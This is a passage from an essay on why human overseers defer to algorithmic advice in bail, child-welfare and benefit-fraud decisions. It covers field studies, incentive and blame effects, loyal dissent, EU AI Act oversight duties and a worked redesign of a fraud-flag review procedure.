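A caseworker may accept wrong advice even when her screen shows the evidence, the system's uncertainty and a "reject" button, because rejecting it requires a supervisor's signature or because thirty more cases are waiting. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 16 of 20 child-welfare staff said that constraints such as high caseloads and lack of time kept them from using algorithms as intended. In Reno, Jager said he was following a policy, which a better display would not have changed.

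Making it easier to overrule a machine only helps if people overrule it for good reasons. That is hard to check outside the laboratory, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court.

### Judges who override risk scores

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and usually comes with a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and early 2020.

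A judge may override a recommendation because she is stricter than the algorithm's designers, even if she agrees with its predictions. To remove the effect of strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again, her choices led to two more such cases than the algorithm's would have. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and more lenient judges had released similar defendants.

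On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

An employer can't tell the better judges from the worse ones just by counting overrides, because both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious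 violent offence while on release.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 bail hearings from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge was shown its recommendation in a random half of the hearings. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge could not see it and in 24.5% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed few decisions, and it did not make them more accurate. But following the recommendation every time would have been worse, mainly because the algorithm recommended cash bail for many people who would have caused no trouble.

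The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Dane County algorithm's recommendations as given, including their strictness, and the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge when the two disagreed. It could have ranked defendants well and still set its threshold for cash bail too low. The trial also covered only one judge, who may have been one of the few who override well. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the wider research on AI in the courts, finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

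### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The system labelled the most serious cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether the workers had noticed the errors.

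Workers did overrule the faulty scores to some extent. They investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Those overrides probably improved decisions, since the investigators found families who needed help. The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high, because workers still investigated most of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory.

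De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could still open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not, and because they had learned to screen calls before the county introduced the software. Someone hired later might not have known what to look for.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more recent trial that measured what happened to the children. It took place at an American child-protection agency where teams of about five people meet each morning to decide which families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They looked it up in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

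Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of the high-scoring children. The teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Their notes mentioned family structure and recent changes more often, and Grimon and Mills think that teams with the score didn't have to search through old records and could concentrate on the new allegation.

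Grimon and Mills also conclude that staff with the score would outperform the algorithm alone. The law did not allow them to test an algorithm-only group, so they estimated its results under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, and the difference in harm to children was not statistically significant. Their claim that forcing staff to investigate every child with a top score would have gained little is better supported. Without the tool, children scoring 20 whom the teams did not investigate later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With it, the figure was 0.1, so the teams were already finding most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught.

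These teams may have used their discretion better than the bail judges because they decided together, because the tool gave a score without recommending an action, or because the tool left out the new allegation, so the teams always had information that it lacked. The studies differ in all three ways, and none of them varied one feature at a time.

### How workplaces produce deference

Checking a machine's advice takes time. Human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review, as Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, points out in the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). They also need other information to check the advice against. If Allegheny County had replaced its records with the score, its staff could not have caught the fault however much time they had.

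Targets for agreement with a system can prevent even a perfect reviewer from correcting all its errors. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and managers expect staff to agree with it in at least 95. A reviewer who spotted all ten errors could correct only five without missing the target.

Blame has a similar effect when it falls mainly on people who override. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong. An employee who thinks only about blame will override when

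*q* × blame for following wrong advice > (1 − *q*) × blame for overriding right advice

If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, an employee who wants to minimise blame will override the machine only when she thinks the chance that it is wrong exceeds 80%. She will therefore follow some advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

Bail decisions in Kentucky suggest that blame matters in practice. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed what judges did even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. If judges had cared only about accuracy, a recommendation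 that added nothing to the prediction should have made little difference. Albright's explanation is that judges faced less blame for mistakes, since a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the recommendation.

This result is some of the best field evidence for Milgram's idea that people act differently when they can pass on responsibility. However, the recommendations may also have shown judges how much risk the court system was willing to accept. The result also doesn't show how responsible anyone felt.

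Making people answerable does not always reduce deference. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a harmless one who stays in jail, so following a recommendation to detain was probably safer for the judge. Accountability should work better when employees answer for both kinds of mistake.

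### Colleagues who object

An employee who reviews cases alone never sees anyone else reject the machine's advice. Milgram's results suggest this matters, because few of his participants continued to the end after two fellow Teachers had refused, and none went on once two Experimenters disagreed with each other.

In Milgram's experiments, peers who refused to continue showed the participant that a person could stop without terrible consequences. An employee learns much the same when a co-worker rejects a machine's recommendation without getting into trouble. But refusing was always right in Milgram's laboratory once the Learner had protested, whereas a colleague who distrusts a good system can persuade others to reject sound advice. A workplace therefore needs people who object to particular recommendations and give reasons that others can check.

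Disagreement between authorities is harder to copy from Milgram's experiments into the workplace. His participants could resolve the conflict by giving no more shocks, but a benefits officer whose manager and software disagree has no such neutral option, because the claimant's payment either continues or stops. Unless the employer decides in advance what happens when they disagree, a busy officer may side with whichever is less trouble.

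### Loyal dissent

People who object to what a group does may still be loyal to it. Dominic Packer, the psychologist who analysed when Milgram's participants refused, proposed the normative conflict model to explain when group members speak up. People who identify weakly with a group tend to drift away when they dislike what it does. Those who identify strongly usually conform, but will challenge a group norm if they believe it harms the group. Group Processes Lab's *Research Program*, Packer's own summary of his work, describes several studies that support this. In two experiments with Alison Chasteen, strongly identified members became willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could damage their group.

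Workplace studies offer similar evidence. In *Loyal rebels?*, Dahling and Gutworth studied employees who break rules to help their organisation or the people it serves. Employees who identified more with the organisation broke rules this way more often, but only if they also felt a strong conflict with its rules. In *Voices of Loyal Members*, Jung and Choi (2025) surveyed 455 South Korean military cadets and their supervisors. Cadets who identified more with their institution spoke up more. Speaking up was linked to better performance ratings only among those who identified strongly, so cadets who felt less attached had little to gain from it.

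These workplace findings are correlations, and none of the research involved a machine. The model also shares a weakness with engaged followership, since loyalty can lead to either obedience or dissent. It predicts which only if researchers measure beforehand whether people think the group is harming itself. Dahling and Gutworth did this in effect by measuring conflict with the rules.

If the model is right, an employer can get staff to challenge the machine more without weakening their loyalty. A fraud investigator who cares about her agency's purpose may confirm every flag if she thinks that purpose is to catch cheats, but if she thinks it is to pay people what they are owed, each wrongful suspension is a failure of the agency and a loyal reason to object. Her colleagues' reaction may depend on whose side she appears to take. *Social Identity and Dissent*, which reports experiments with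 left- and right-leaning Israelis, found that people punished dissent more when it agreed with the rival group, especially if they identified strongly with their own. An investigator whose objections sound like those of the agency's critics may therefore meet more hostility than one who raises the same problem as a matter of accuracy.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as some facial recognition, Article 14 also requires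 two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt the police.

These duties do not apply yet, because amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them less than a week before most were due to begin. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The first group includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, suppliers can generally keep selling a model without extra obligations if it was lawfully on the market before the relevant date and its design stays the same.

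Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers what overseers should be able to do, but leaves much to the employer. It sets no minimum time for each case and doesn't mention targets for how often overseers agree with the machine. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since ChatGPT's errors misled even doctors trained in AI. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority and support, which may be more useful if regulators interpret it to include time and protection from blame.

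Green makes a more basic criticism. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, even if that official almost never catches its errors. The problem extends beyond Europe. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human reviewer as the default safeguard in current American policy on government AI.

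The bail judges who overrode at random support Green's view of what people reviewing machine advice can do, but the child-welfare staff show that it is too pessimistic as a general rule. His remedy makes sense either way. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, instead of assuming that any human reviewer is a safeguard.

### Changing a procedure for benefit-fraud flags

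Suppose a benefits agency uses software that flags 400 claims a month as probable fraud, of which 300 are fraudulent and 100 are not. An officer can stop a payment by clicking "confirm", but to reject a flag she has to write a justification and get her manager to sign it. Officers spend about six minutes on each case, and managers expect them to agree with the software 95% of the time, which allows only 20 rejections a month. Even if six minutes is enough to recognise every mistake, officers who meet the target will stop payments to at least 80 innocent people.

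The agency first drops the target and the manager's signature. Officers write a sentence of explanation whether they confirm or reject a flag, so both choices take the same amount of work. Managers also promise in writing not to penalise an officer for honestly but wrongly confirming or rejecting a flag if she made the required checks.

Next, the agency makes time for those checks. A proper check takes 45 minutes, so 400 would take 300 hours, and the agency can spare only 150. It therefore sends officers the 200 flags that involve the most money, and forbids stopping any payment because of an unchecked flag. The earlier six-minute reviews hid the harm to innocent claimants. Under the new arrangement some fraud will go on for longer, but the agency can see this and decide whether to hire more staff.

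Officers also need better information. They can see the records behind each flag, and they write down their own view before the software's score appears. The claimant receives a letter explaining the suspicion and has two weeks to reply. For example, someone who seems to have two jobs may only have changed employers mid-month, which a payslip would show.

If the officer and the software disagree, a second officer reviews the case without knowing which of them wanted to stop the payment. Payments to the claimant continue until the second officer decides. The review gives the first officer a colleague who may support her objection, and it catches some of her mistakes.

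Managers then start telling staff that the aim is to pay every claimant the right amount, and each month they report wrongful suspensions next to the fraud detected. When several officers object to the same kind of flag, the team that maintains the software has to investigate and reply. According to Packer's model, the most committed officers should now be among the first to point out a recurring error.

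Finally, the agency tests the new procedure by introducing it in half of its offices, chosen at random. Specialists fully investigate a random sample of both confirmed and rejected flags, and officers learn the results for their own cases. Suppose that 150 of the 200 flags are right and 50 are wrong, and the audit suggests that officers reject 30 of the wrong flags and 15 of the right ones. They then decide 165 cases correctly, compared with 150 if they had confirmed every flag.

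If officers instead rejected 20 wrong flags and 40 right ones, they would be correct in only 130 cases. The agency might then give officers more training, or let only those with good audit results reject flags on their own. It should not order everyone to confirm every flag, because that would stop the payments of 50 innocent people a month. If officers cannot learn to find those 50, the agency has to improve the software or stop using it.
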